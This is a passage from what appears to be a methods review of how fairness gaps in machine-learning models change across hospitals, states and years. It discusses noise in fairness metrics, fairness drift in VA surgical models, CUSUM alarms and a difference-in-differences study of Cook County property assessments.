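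A small sample can even reverse the direction of a measured gap. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) measured the gender gap in true positive rates for a model that predicts whether someone is a surgeon. The gap was negative in most samples, but positive in some of those with 10,000 or 20,000 records. A sample of 10,000 records yielded only 41 predicted surgeons in the test set. *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) found that the uncertainty in a fairness measure was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

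Noise also makes gaps look larger on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this for several common measures, including the difference between the best and worst group. That difference cannot be negative, so chance errors do not cancel out. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of five groups. With 500 people per group, the measured gap between the best and worst groups will average about 4 points. With 50 per group, it will average about 13 points. A hospital that tests a model on a smaller sample than the developer used will therefore tend to find a larger gap, even if the true gap is the same.

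For the variance of performance across K groups, the inflation has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ_k σ_k²,

where σ_k² is the sampling variance of group k's result. For a rate μ_k measured on n_k people, it equals μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the second term. Bootstrap intervals need a larger correction, because resampling adds a second round of noise to records that already contain one. In a simulation with 100 equally accurate groups of 50 people, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance, which was zero. With the larger correction, 99.7% of them did.

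The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. On an income dataset from the 1994 US census survey, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. Statisticians already use the basic correction in meta-analysis to estimate how much results really vary between studies, and they could use it to estimate how much gaps really vary between hospitals.

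Testing whether a gap has changed takes even more data than measuring it once, because it requires estimating four rates, one for each of two groups in each of two settings. Suppose a model finds 80% of the sick patients in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap, researchers would need about 500 sick patients from each group in each setting. If 6% of patients are sick, they would need more than 8,000 patients per group in each setting.

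### Racial gaps in predictions of death

Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied many more moves from one setting to another than Schrouff and colleagues did. They used records of 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. At each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a logistic regression model to predict death in hospital, then tested it at the others. Each model used 14 features: age, whether the stay was for planned surgery, and 12 vital signs and laboratory values. Each training and test sample had 1,631 stays, and they repeated the sampling 100 times.

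The study compared the model's false negative rate for African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with its rate for everyone else. The false negative rate is the share of patients who died whom the model had not flagged. When a model was moved from one hospital to another, the median size of the gap between the two groups was about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 4.6 to 16.8 points. The rate was higher for the minority group in some moves and for the majority in others. The gap did not follow the models' overall accuracy or calibration, so a hospital could not infer it from either.

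Chance could produce most of this spread. Suppose 98 of the 1,631 test patients die, 15 of them from the minority group, and the model misses 30% of deaths in both groups. The true gap is then zero, but the median measured gap would be about 9 points, and the middle half of the results would range from about 4 to 15 points. The published spread is therefore weak evidence that the gap truly varied, although this calculation does not prove that the models were fair, because the actual numbers of deaths differed between hospitals. One hospital had only 74 minority patients. At typical death rates, between three and seven of them would have died, so missing one more death would raise the false negative rate by at least 14 points.

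The researchers also pooled the hospitals into four regions and used samples of 5,000 stays. The median gap fell to 4 points, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 1.8 to 7.4. Larger samples alone could explain the decrease, since the same calculation with 5,000 patients gives a median of about 5 points. For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. The paper reports a p-value of 0.00001 for the gap being above zero, but the wide interval is the better guide because the test treated the 100 overlapping samples as independent.

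The evidence that overall accuracy falls is stronger. The median AUC fell by 0.018 between hospitals, and a model from the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087. More recent mortality models lost about 0.06 to 0.115 when they were trained on one hospital's data and tested on another's (*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, 2026). These figures are for all patients together and don't measure gaps between groups.

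### What the discovered graph can establish

Unlike most researchers who have tested models at many sites, Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues also looked for causes. They pooled the hospitals' records, added the hospital as a variable, as Mooij and colleagues had proposed, and used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference to build a causal graph rather than drawing one by hand. The algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes, tests which variables are independent once others are known, then keeps the arrows compatible with the results.

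In the resulting graph, the hospital had direct arrows to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values. It affected the remaining features only through other features. Race had direct arrows to nine features, including planned surgery, and the hospital directly affected four of those nine. The researchers think the arrow from race to planned surgery may reflect unequal access to specialist care, and they treat race as a stand-in for social processes such as racism.

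If the independence tests are right, vital signs and laboratory values differed between hospitals even among patients who were alike on the other recorded variables, so the hospitals differed in more than their mix of patients. This narrows the search to a few measurements that a hospital could check. The researchers also added each hospital's region, size and teaching status to the graph, and found that these did not account for all the differences.

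But the graph cannot show that these differences caused the racial gap. Arrows from hospital and race to body temperature do not show whether the hospital affects both groups alike. A thermometer that reads half a degree high for everyone would produce the same arrows as one that reads high for only one group. The arrows also do not measure how much each difference contributes to the gap, which an attribution method would. And an arrow is direct only in the sense that no recorded variable lies between the two it connects. The database lacked information on staff workload, budgets and local wealth, any of which could lie between a hospital and its patients' test results.

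The researchers also measured the total difference between each pair of hospitals' data. This difference correlated only weakly with the loss in overall performance, so a hospital could not use it to predict whether a model from another hospital would work.

### Whether a model made fair in one place stays fair

Yang and colleagues ran a larger test with chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from Boston and tested them on five other datasets, two from Maryland and one each from California, Spain and Vietnam. The models classified images for three conditions or for no sign of disease. The researchers measured the difference between groups in how often the models missed disease, with groups defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race combined.

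In Boston, special training methods largely closed the gaps between groups of patients. The rate at which an ordinary model missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and some of the methods closed this gap with little loss in AUC. But the models that were fairest in Boston for a given diagnosis and attribute were not reliably the fairest elsewhere. The correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and combinations of sex and race. Of the 16 correlations, five were negative, as mentioned earlier, and three were positive but weak, so a smaller gap in Boston was a useful guide in only half of the cases. Overall AUC in Boston was a much more consistent guide to AUC elsewhere. The evidence on race is limited to the Boston and California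 data, which were the only data that recorded it.

Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the target. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice with only source data. They first excluded models with a much lower AUC than the best ordinary model. They applied each rule in 42 combinations of target dataset, diagnosis and attribute, and compared the chosen model's gap in the target with the smallest gap any of the models had there.

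Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the source. To measure that information, the researchers froze each model's features and trained a second classifier to predict the group from them. In a separate comparison of training methods, the method with the lowest average gap in the targets penalises a model when a second network can recognise the group from the model's features. A plausible explanation is that a model can achieve a small gap in Boston by using group membership in a way that works only for Boston's patients.

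The advantage of this rule is probably less certain than the published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ implies. The test ranked the results of two rules, and with 42 results for each rule, its p-value cannot be lower than about 10⁻²⁴, so the calculation must have counted random redraws of the 42 results as new evidence. The rule also has a drawback, because for the task of recognising X-rays with no sign of disease, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration. This is the conflict between separation and sufficiency described earlier.

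The same problem appears outside medicine, in US census survey data. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a model on one state's 2018 data for the income task described earlier, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on the other 49 states. Both accuracy and the racial demographic parity gap changed substantially, and could move in either direction. They then set a separate threshold for each racial group so that the gap nearly vanished in the training state. In other states, these thresholds often didn't produce equal rates of positive predictions. Results were similarly unpredictable when the goal was equal true positive rates.

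The effect of a correction also varied from state to state when researchers trained and tested it within a single state. A method that rewrites the features to hide group membership reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Setting thresholds by group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

Another experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests one possible reason the states differed, though they did not test why. Using national data from 1994, they varied the income that counted as high between $6,000 and $70,000, and the fairness gaps changed considerably. A larger share of people earn over $50,000 in a rich state than in a poor one, so predicting who does is a different task in each. The national samples were large, but some states had few members of some racial groups, and the researchers warn against drawing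 conclusions from such small groups.

### Local models and pooled records

As with the skin cancer clinics, comparing a borrowed model with a locally trained one helps show whether a gap between groups comes from the target population or from moving the model. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison at four US universities, using records that represented more than 200,000 enrolled students a year. The models predicted whether first-year students would return the following autumn. The gap was the largest difference in AUC among four groups, defined by sex and underrepresented minority status.

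The borrowed models' gaps did not differ significantly from the local models' gaps in any comparison. Averaging the predictions of models from the other three universities also matched a local model in AUC and fairness. Most of the models, local and borrowed, performed unequally across groups, and women outside the underrepresented minorities had the lowest AUC in 17 of 24 cases. This suggests that the inequality came mostly from the students' data or the task. But the study could have missed moderate differences, because one university had only about 1,000 students in its training data.

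Training a separate model for each place helped in the census data. The table shows the national results from Ding and colleagues. The gap is the percentage of white people whom the model predicted to have a high income minus the same percentage for Black people.

| Correction | One national model: accuracy | One national model: gap | Separate state models: accuracy | Separate state models: gap |
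|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Rewritten features | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Thresholds by group | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

With group thresholds, the separate models were one percentage point more accurate, and the national gap stayed close to zero. Large gaps within states can cancel out in the national figure if they run in opposite directions, so a developer has to decide whether to require equality in each state or only across the country.

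Small hospitals may have too few records to train their own model, so they might add data from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using 12 hospitals from the same database as the mortality study. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy on 400 patients from the first hospital. At one hospital, data from any of the others improved accuracy for white and Black patients but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, overall accuracy rose but accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell considerably, even when the added patients came from the same hospital.

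The researchers then looked for a way to choose helpful data in advance. Neither the number nor the share of added patients from a group predicted whether accuracy for that group would improve. A score for how closely the two hospitals' patients resembled each other did not predict it either. In a test set of 400, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients has only 40, so one extra error changes the group's accuracy by 2.5 points. The researchers could therefore have missed a real but modest relationship.

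Accuracy did vary with a simpler quantity, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If a model flags 30% of a group in which 10% have the outcome, it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. Recalibrating the scores can reduce this difference, and Tan and colleagues found that combining recalibration with added data worked best.

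### Inferring the cause from a changed gap

These studies used different comparisons and thresholds, which limits what their results reveal about causes.

| Study | Comparison for the gap in the target | Threshold in the target | Search for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues | gap in the source | set to the target's death rate | causal discovery |
| Yang and colleagues | gap in the source | chosen again for each dataset | tests for differences in the data; change split by group |
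| Ding and colleagues | gap in the training state | unchanged | none |
| Gardner and colleagues | gap of a local model | not needed for AUC | none |

When the classifier stays the same, some diagnosis is possible without a causal graph. Under the condition for demographic parity given earlier, the inputs must have differed between states within at least one racial group wherever the gap in the census data changed by more than chance. A different racial mix or a different relationship between the inputs and income cannot explain the change. This fits the later test by Chen and colleagues, which suggested that states differed mostly in their inputs.

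Similar reasoning would be useful for X-rays. In an anti-causal task, a change in prevalence alone does not affect how often a fixed classifier misses disease in each group, so a changed gap would suggest a change in the images or the labels. But Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset to get the best balance between finding cases and avoiding false alarms, and that choice depends on prevalence. If a change in prevalence led to a higher threshold, and the model then missed another 5% of the sick patients in one group and another 15% in the other, the difference between the groups would change by 10 percentage points even though the images and labels were the same. The mortality study has the same limitation. Tests for differences in the X-ray data did not narrow the causes either, because every distribution the researchers examined had changed significantly.

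AUC does not require choosing a threshold, but it can miss unfair decisions. The share of students who returned ranged from 57% to 98% across the four universities. A threshold that works well at one university could flag far too many students at another, and more in one group than in the other, even if the AUC gap stayed the same.

Because of privacy law, the universities shared only their trained models, so nobody could pool the students' records and test which mechanisms differed. Each university could instead publish the number of students for each combination of group, outcome and score range. Those counts would be enough to check whether scores had changed among students in the same group with the same outcome, although they might identify individual students in the smallest groups.

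## The same model as the years pass

Even in a single hospital, the data a model receives change from year to year as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. The source is then the year in which developers built the model, and each later year is a new target. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, used the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes by different amounts in different groups. At the time, hospitals had no agreed way to test for fairness drift and no guidance on when to switch a model off because of it.

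The same paper includes a case in which a model's performance collapsed because a hospital began to apply it to a much broader range of patients, rather than because time had passed. The model, used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, predicts which patients will consider or attempt suicide. In its first year, about 1 in 19 flagged patients did so within 30 days. In February 2021, after the expansion, the figure fell to about 1 in 136, but among the original kind of patient it was still about 1 in 22.

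### Ten years of predictions about surgery

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured fairness drift in the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Using operations from 2013, they trained three random forests (models that average many decision trees), one each to predict death within 30 days of surgery, unplanned readmission and pneumonia. They then tested the models for every quarter from 2014 to September 2023. The dataset covers 1,739,666 operations, 172,345 of them from 2013. The models did not use race or ethnicity. The researchers compared women with men and Black patients with white patients, because other racial groups were too small to follow by quarter.

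Each model flags patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission or 3.7% for pneumonia. The table shows the gaps in the 2013 test data, in percentage points. A positive number means the value is higher for women or for Black patients.

| Comparison | Measure | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Accuracy | 12.5 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
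| | Sensitivity | 8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| | Specificity | 12.5 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Black minus white | Accuracy | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| | Sensitivity | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| | Specificity | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

These figures imply equalized odds gaps of about 11, 13 and 14 points by sex, and about 4, 1 and 2 points by race. Some are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the sex difference in sensitivity to deaths is wide, from −22.5 to 21.5 points, because few women died. As in the earlier label-shift example, even a good model would be expected to show part of the large gaps by sex, because all three complications were less common in women. Davis and colleagues were therefore more interested in how the gaps changed than in their initial size.

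About 99% of patients survive, so the death model's accuracy (77.6%) is almost the same as its specificity (77.5%). A wider accuracy gap in this study therefore mostly means that false alarms have become more common in one group than in the other.

### How the gaps moved

All three models became less accurate and less well calibrated over time when nobody updated them. The accuracy and specificity gaps between women and men widened for every outcome. Accuracy was higher for women at the start, so false alarms must have increased more among men.

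The pneumonia model lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients. It had been slightly more accurate for Black patients in 2013, so the gap presumably closed and then reversed. The readmission model deteriorated more than the other two overall, but its racial gaps stayed about the same. A hospital could not have inferred either result from each model's overall accuracy.

Calibration by sex moved the opposite way from accuracy. The researchers measured it with an index of the average distance between predicted and observed risk. In the pneumonia model, calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, which narrowed the gap between them. Someone who monitored only that gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness, even though calibration had not improved for either sex.

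### What recalibration did

The researchers also ran a second version of each model with automatic updates. Software compared the predictions with recent outcomes and issued an alert when calibration deteriorated. A statistical procedure then chose between leaving the model alone and applying one of three corrections to its scores, from a simple shift to a flexible curve. Each correction used all patients' records together and applied equally to everyone. Over the ten years, the software recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

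| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | widened | returned nearly to its 2013 size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | widened | widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | widened | widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | widened | widened |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | narrowed | stable, and larger than without updates in later years |

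Davis and colleagues say in their discussion that updating partly reduced the widening in the third row, but they found no statistically significant effect when they tested this (p = 0.73 to 0.75).

A simple recalibration changes everyone's scores without changing their order. If the threshold stays fixed, this has the same effect as moving the threshold for everyone. As with the new thresholds in the X-ray study, a gap between groups changes if one group has a larger share of people with scores near the threshold.

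A recalibration that lowers the scores removes true alarms as well as false ones. The updates restored the readmission model's accuracy but left its sensitivity lower than in 2013, so it missed a larger share of readmissions.

The last row of the table is the main case in which updating widened a gap, but the updates still improved calibration for both sexes. They helped men more because men had 91% of the operations, so a correction fitted to all patients is mostly a correction for men. Reversing the updates to close the gap would be a mistake, since it would make calibration worse for women as well as men.

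### Which mechanisms may have changed

Davis and colleagues describe the drift but do not identify its causes. We can still draw some inferences from their figures about the arrows from S, which now distinguishes 2013 from a later year.

Women had 7.6% of the operations in 2013 and 11.5% in 2023. This demographic shift cannot explain the wider gaps between women and men, though it could affect the racial gaps.

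The fall in specificity is more informative. Complications are rare, so nearly all flagged patients are false alarms, and a large fall in specificity means the model flagged a larger share of patients. With a fixed threshold, this can happen within one sex only if the model's inputs have changed. In the records, heart failure rose from 9.9% of cases in 2013 to 12.3% of later ones, kidney failure from 11.5% to 14.6%, and complicated hypertension from 5.9% to 10.5%. Patients may have been sicker, or doctors may have recorded their illnesses more thoroughly, and either would be an arrow from S to X.

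Readmissions nevertheless fell, from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. If patients looked sicker in their records but returned to hospital less often, the same features probably implied a lower risk than before, which suggests an arrow from S to Y. Better aftercare or a change in coding that made moderately ill patients look severely ill could explain this. The worsening calibration also suggests an arrow from S to Y, although an imperfectly fitted model can lose calibration when only its inputs change.

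The pandemic probably added several arrows at once. It could have changed which operations went ahead, how often patients caught pneumonia and how willing they were to return to hospital. All three outcome rates were unusual in 2020, and the software recalibrated two of the models twice that year. Davis and colleagues also cite a sepsis model that users temporarily disabled after its alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the pandemic.

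A researcher with access to the records could also run the tests described earlier for each arrow, comparing years instead of hospitals. Small groups would again limit what these tests could detect. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter, and at most about 87 of these led to pneumonia, so the model's sensitivity for women in any one quarter has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The ten-year trends are more reliable than any single quarter, but the researchers tested many of them and used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 instead of correcting for the number of tests.

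### Retraining on the newest records

Retraining a model can change which patients it ranks above others, whereas recalibration mostly preserves the ranking. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of retraining a model that predicted whether a patient under 20 with type 1 diabetes would have more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar in a week. The data came from four public datasets with 496 patients and about 11,300 weekly records.

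The researchers split each dataset into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch. They retrained a logistic regression on all earlier batches, on the latest batch alone, or on a random sample of earlier records about as large as one batch. A fourth version was never retrained. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates between two groups.

| Groups defined by | Never retrained | Latest batch | Random sample | All earlier batches |
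|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Caregiver's education | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Household income | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In Bilionis and colleagues' averages, retraining on the latest batch widened the gaps by age, education and income compared with retraining on all earlier batches, but produced the smallest gap by sex. Compared with never retraining, it widened only the gap by age. These results are more mixed than the researchers' statement that retraining on the latest batch consistently increased disparities.

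The random sample was about the same size as a batch, but training on it gave a higher AUC than training on the latest batch (0.64 to 0.65, against 0.60 to 0.61) and smaller gaps for three of the four attributes. The amount of training data therefore does not explain why the latest batch did worse. One likely reason is that weekly records drawn from all earlier batches come from more patients than the records in one batch. The latest batch may have included too few different patients, a problem that a hospital with thousands of recent patients might not have.

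All these gaps are uncertain because each batch had only about 17 to 30 patients, and noise makes measured gaps look larger, as Lum and colleagues showed. The study also found that retraining changed predictions for individuals in ways the gaps do not measure. If one patient gains an alert and another in the same group loses one, the group's rate stays the same. By the researchers' definition, predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older patients and 1.3% of younger ones.

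### Alarms for a widening gap

A hospital that measures a gap repeatedly needs a rule for telling a real change from noise. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a standard rule from quality control, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), on simulated patients. After each window of 1,200 patients, the monitor updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + g_t − g_0 − k),

where g_t is the latest gap, g_0 is the usual gap and k is a small allowance, set at 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, h. Their gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, rather than the average of the two.

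Small rises in the gap add up if they persist. With a usual gap of 0.20 and a limit of 0.31 on the running total, a lasting rise to 0.25 adds 0.045 per window and sets off the alarm in the seventh window, after 8,400 patients. A single bad window adds its excess only once, and the total then gradually falls back to zero.

Roy and colleagues simulated 16 diseases, each in three random cohorts. Starting halfway through, they made the model miss more and more sick patients in a disadvantaged group. They set h as a multiple of the gap's usual standard deviation.

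| Limit | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

A stricter limit greatly reduced false alarms, with only a few more missed changes. But at the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random cohorts, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. A limit tuned on one population may therefore be too sensitive or too slow in another, much as the fairness correction fitted in general intensive care failed in the cardiac units.

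The simulated change was severe, so detection rates would probably be lower for the slow drift in the surgical data. For a gap of 5 points, Roy and colleagues calculate a 73% chance of detection with 8,000 people in each group and 88% with 12,000. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because the total would rise in the same way after a change in the patients, the equipment or the recording of outcomes.

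### A natural experiment with property values

The decade's changes affected every hospital in the surgical data, so there are no unaffected hospitals for comparison. A natural experiment can supply such a comparison, because some places receive a change before others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied one in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The model there estimates home values, and each estimate helps set the owner's property tax. Because the model is not a classifier, true and false positive rates don't apply.

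Owners of cheaper homes in the county had long paid too much property tax, because the county assessed their homes at a higher fraction of market value than it did expensive homes. Until 2018, the county valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, followed by undocumented manual changes. A new assessor then introduced a system that used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and more detailed data on location. The county revalues a third of its area each year and leaves those values unchanged for the next two years, so it began using the new system in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022, and in the southern and western suburbs (the South) in 2023.

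### What the price slope measures

Liu's main measure comes from homes that sold. For each sale, Liu takes the logarithm of the ratio between assessed value and sale price, then fits a line:

ln(assessed value / price) = a + b × ln(price).

The slope b is zero if cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio on average, and negative if cheap homes have higher ratios. When the price doubles, the ratio is multiplied by 2^b. In Chicago in 2020, b was −0.43, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26% lower.

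A slope of zero is an unrealistic target because sale prices depend partly on luck. Suppose every assessment equals the home's true value, but an eager buyer or a rushed seller moves the price up or down. A home that sold for too much looks expensive and under-assessed, and one that sold for too little looks cheap and over-assessed. If luck accounts for 10% of the variation in log prices, the slope will be −0.10 even though every assessment is correct. Changes in the slope are therefore easier to interpret than its level.

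### The effect of the new system

Liu compares changes in the slope, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in Chicago's slope) − (change in the suburbs' slope over the same quarters).

The analysis uses the suburbs to estimate what would have happened in Chicago without the new values, which assumes that the slopes in the two areas would otherwise have moved in parallel. The regression also gives each township its own average ratio in every quarter, so a general rise in prices cannot be mistaken for a change in fairness. The Chicago analysis used 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022.

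The new system raised Chicago's slope by an average of 0.216 over two years, removing about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. If the whole change went to the cheaper home, the owner of a $200,000 home would save about $660 a year compared with the owner of a $543,000 one. In the suburbs, the system had no detectable effect on the slope.

| Area and year | Slope with old values | Slope with new values | Estimated effect (standard error) | Average error, previous and new valuation |
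|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.39 | −0.20 | 0.22 (0.04) | 40.0%, 28.0% |
| North, 2022 | −0.23 | −0.21 | 0.04 (0.03) | 17.1%, 15.9% |
| South, 2023 | −0.39 | −0.43 | 0.01 (0.03) | 26.7%, 26.7% |

The two slopes in each row use the same sales, from the year of the revaluation.

The standard errors treat the county's 38 townships as separate pieces of evidence, but the county introduced the system in only three areas. A test that takes this into account gives p = 0.03 for the effect in Chicago, or 0.08 if the analysis leaves out neighbourhoods' racial composition. Another test measures how often an effect as large would appear if one of the other areas had been labelled as treated. With three areas, its p-value cannot be lower than one in three, which is the value Liu reports. The timing is better evidence than any of these p-values. The slope had been fairly steady compared with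 the suburbs, rose in the quarter when the new values took effect, and stayed higher for two years.

Liu also checked other explanations. The same assessor had used an earlier method to revalue the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern suburbs in 2020, and those revaluations changed the slope by at most 0.05. Only in 2021 did the new system include an extra adjustment meant to make assessments fairer to cheap homes. Chicago's 2024 values were calculated without it and kept about two-thirds of the improvement. Liu still cannot separate the effects of the new model, new data and new procedures.

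The evidence is weaker for racial composition. Before the new system, homes in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower ratios than equally priced homes elsewhere. This difference moved toward zero in Chicago under the new system, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Changes of similar size followed three revaluations in the suburbs, including one that used the earlier method, so the new system may not have caused the change in Chicago.

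### When the market moves and the prediction does not

Between revaluations, a home's assessed value stays the same while its price changes. Suppose the county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $320,000. The ratios are 120% and 80%, and the slope between the two homes is −0.29. Three years later, the first home is worth $130,000 and the second $440,000. The ratios are now 92% and 73%, and the slope is −0.20, so the same assessments have become fairer by this measure.

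This is a label shift in a causal task. A home's size and location help determine its price, and the price of a home with given features has changed. As the graph implies, the distribution of predictions stays the same, but a measure that uses the true outcome can change.

Something like this happened in the South, where the overall slope was −0.46 in 2017 and −0.38 in 2020, with the 2017 values still in force. The old system had set those values, so this kind of drift can happen without machine learning. The change in slope is uncertain. Each year's slope has a standard error of about 0.06, so the change would be only about one standard error if the two years' sales were independent samples. The mix of homes sold may also have differed between the two years.

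Comparisons between neighbourhoods give stronger support. The slope between cheap and expensive neighbourhoods went from −0.23 to −0.05 over the same three years, a change of more than two standard errors by the same calculation. In resales of the same homes, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods grew by 11% to 16% a year from 2017 to 2020, while growth in the most expensive fifth never exceeded 10%.

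Drift can also harm the owners of cheaper homes, as it did under the new system. In the northern suburbs, the slope was −0.21 when the new values took effect in 2022. By 2025, the same values gave a slope of −0.30 on that year's sales, and the next revaluation brought it back to −0.19.

Liu suggests that the new system did not help in the South because the market had already corrected part of the problem and because price growth in cheap neighbourhoods suddenly slowed. Prices there grew by 24% in 2021, 19% in 2022 and only 4% in 2023, so values learned from earlier sales came out too high in the places where prices had been rising fastest.

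The first reason explains less than it seems to, because the overall slope in the South just before the new values arrived was about −0.39, the same as in Chicago two years earlier. By the main measure, there was as much left to correct. The differences between neighbourhoods had largely disappeared, and most of what remained lay within neighbourhoods, where luck in sale prices has the most influence. The new system reduced the within-neighbourhood part in Chicago but not in the South, and Liu does not identify why. In reconstructions of the two kinds of model, the more flexible one matched or slightly beat a simple regression from 2019 to 2022, but its error was 0.7 percentage points higher in 2023. This is consistent with it having fitted the old trend too closely, although these were not the models the county used.

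### What each design can show about cause

In both the surgical study and the property study, some predictions came from a fixed source, so the drift must have come from the data. The property study narrows the cause much further, because when assessed values do not change, only prices and the mix of homes sold can explain the drift. Resales of the same homes help to separate these two explanations. In the surgical study, any of the patients' features, treatments and outcomes may have changed since 2013.

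The surgical study is better designed to measure the effect of an update. Davis and colleagues applied the updated and original models to the same patients, so the difference between the two sets of gaps is the effect of updating on the predictions. They did not need Liu's assumption that two places would have changed in parallel. But the comparison was retrospective, so it cannot show how doctors would have responded to the updated scores. The assessments in Cook County did affect people's taxes, and Liu found that the improvement in Chicago remained after owners' appeals.

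A staggered change could help explain drift in hospitals too. If a new coding system reached some hospitals a year before others, researchers could compare how a fixed model's fairness gap changed in the two groups. If the gap changed more in the hospitals that switched first, that would be evidence that the coding system was responsible, provided the gaps had moved in parallel before the switch.

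### When to audit

An audit done only when a model changes would have missed everything that happened to the South's assessments between 2017 and 2020. Liu reviews audit rules from several governments and finds that they require audits on a calendar schedule or when the system changes, but none requires an audit when the market changes.

An audit straight after an update can also give too favourable a picture. In the northern suburbs, such an audit would have found a slope of −0.21 in 2022, but the slope had reached −0.30 by the end of the cycle. An organisation that updates its model on a schedule should therefore measure fairness just before each update as well as after it. Applying the old and new versions to the same recent records would separate the effect of the update from the effect of the changing data, as it did for the surgical models.

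How soon an audit can detect drift depends on which mechanism changed. A hospital can compare patients' features, and the share of each group that a model flags, without waiting for outcomes. This check might have given early warning of the rise in false alarms after surgery, but it would have found nothing in Cook County, where the homes stayed much the same while their prices changed. To detect a label shift, an auditor needs recent outcomes. In a housing market these arrive continuously as homes sell, and for surgery they arrive after 30 days.

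More frequent audits also leave fewer cases in each audit. Pooling four quarters of surgical data would cut the margin of error for sensitivity to pneumonia among women from about 10 points to 5, but a sudden change could go unnoticed for most of a year. One compromise is to check large groups every quarter and small ones over longer periods.

Liu suggests tracking the ratio of assessed to market value in each part of the market and triggering a full audit when the ratios diverge. Nobody has shown that this works better than auditing on a fixed schedule, and the simulations by Roy and colleagues suggest that each organisation would have to set the trigger using its own data. A fixed schedule is still useful as a backup, because even the most sensitive monitor in those simulations missed 7 of 48 severe changes.
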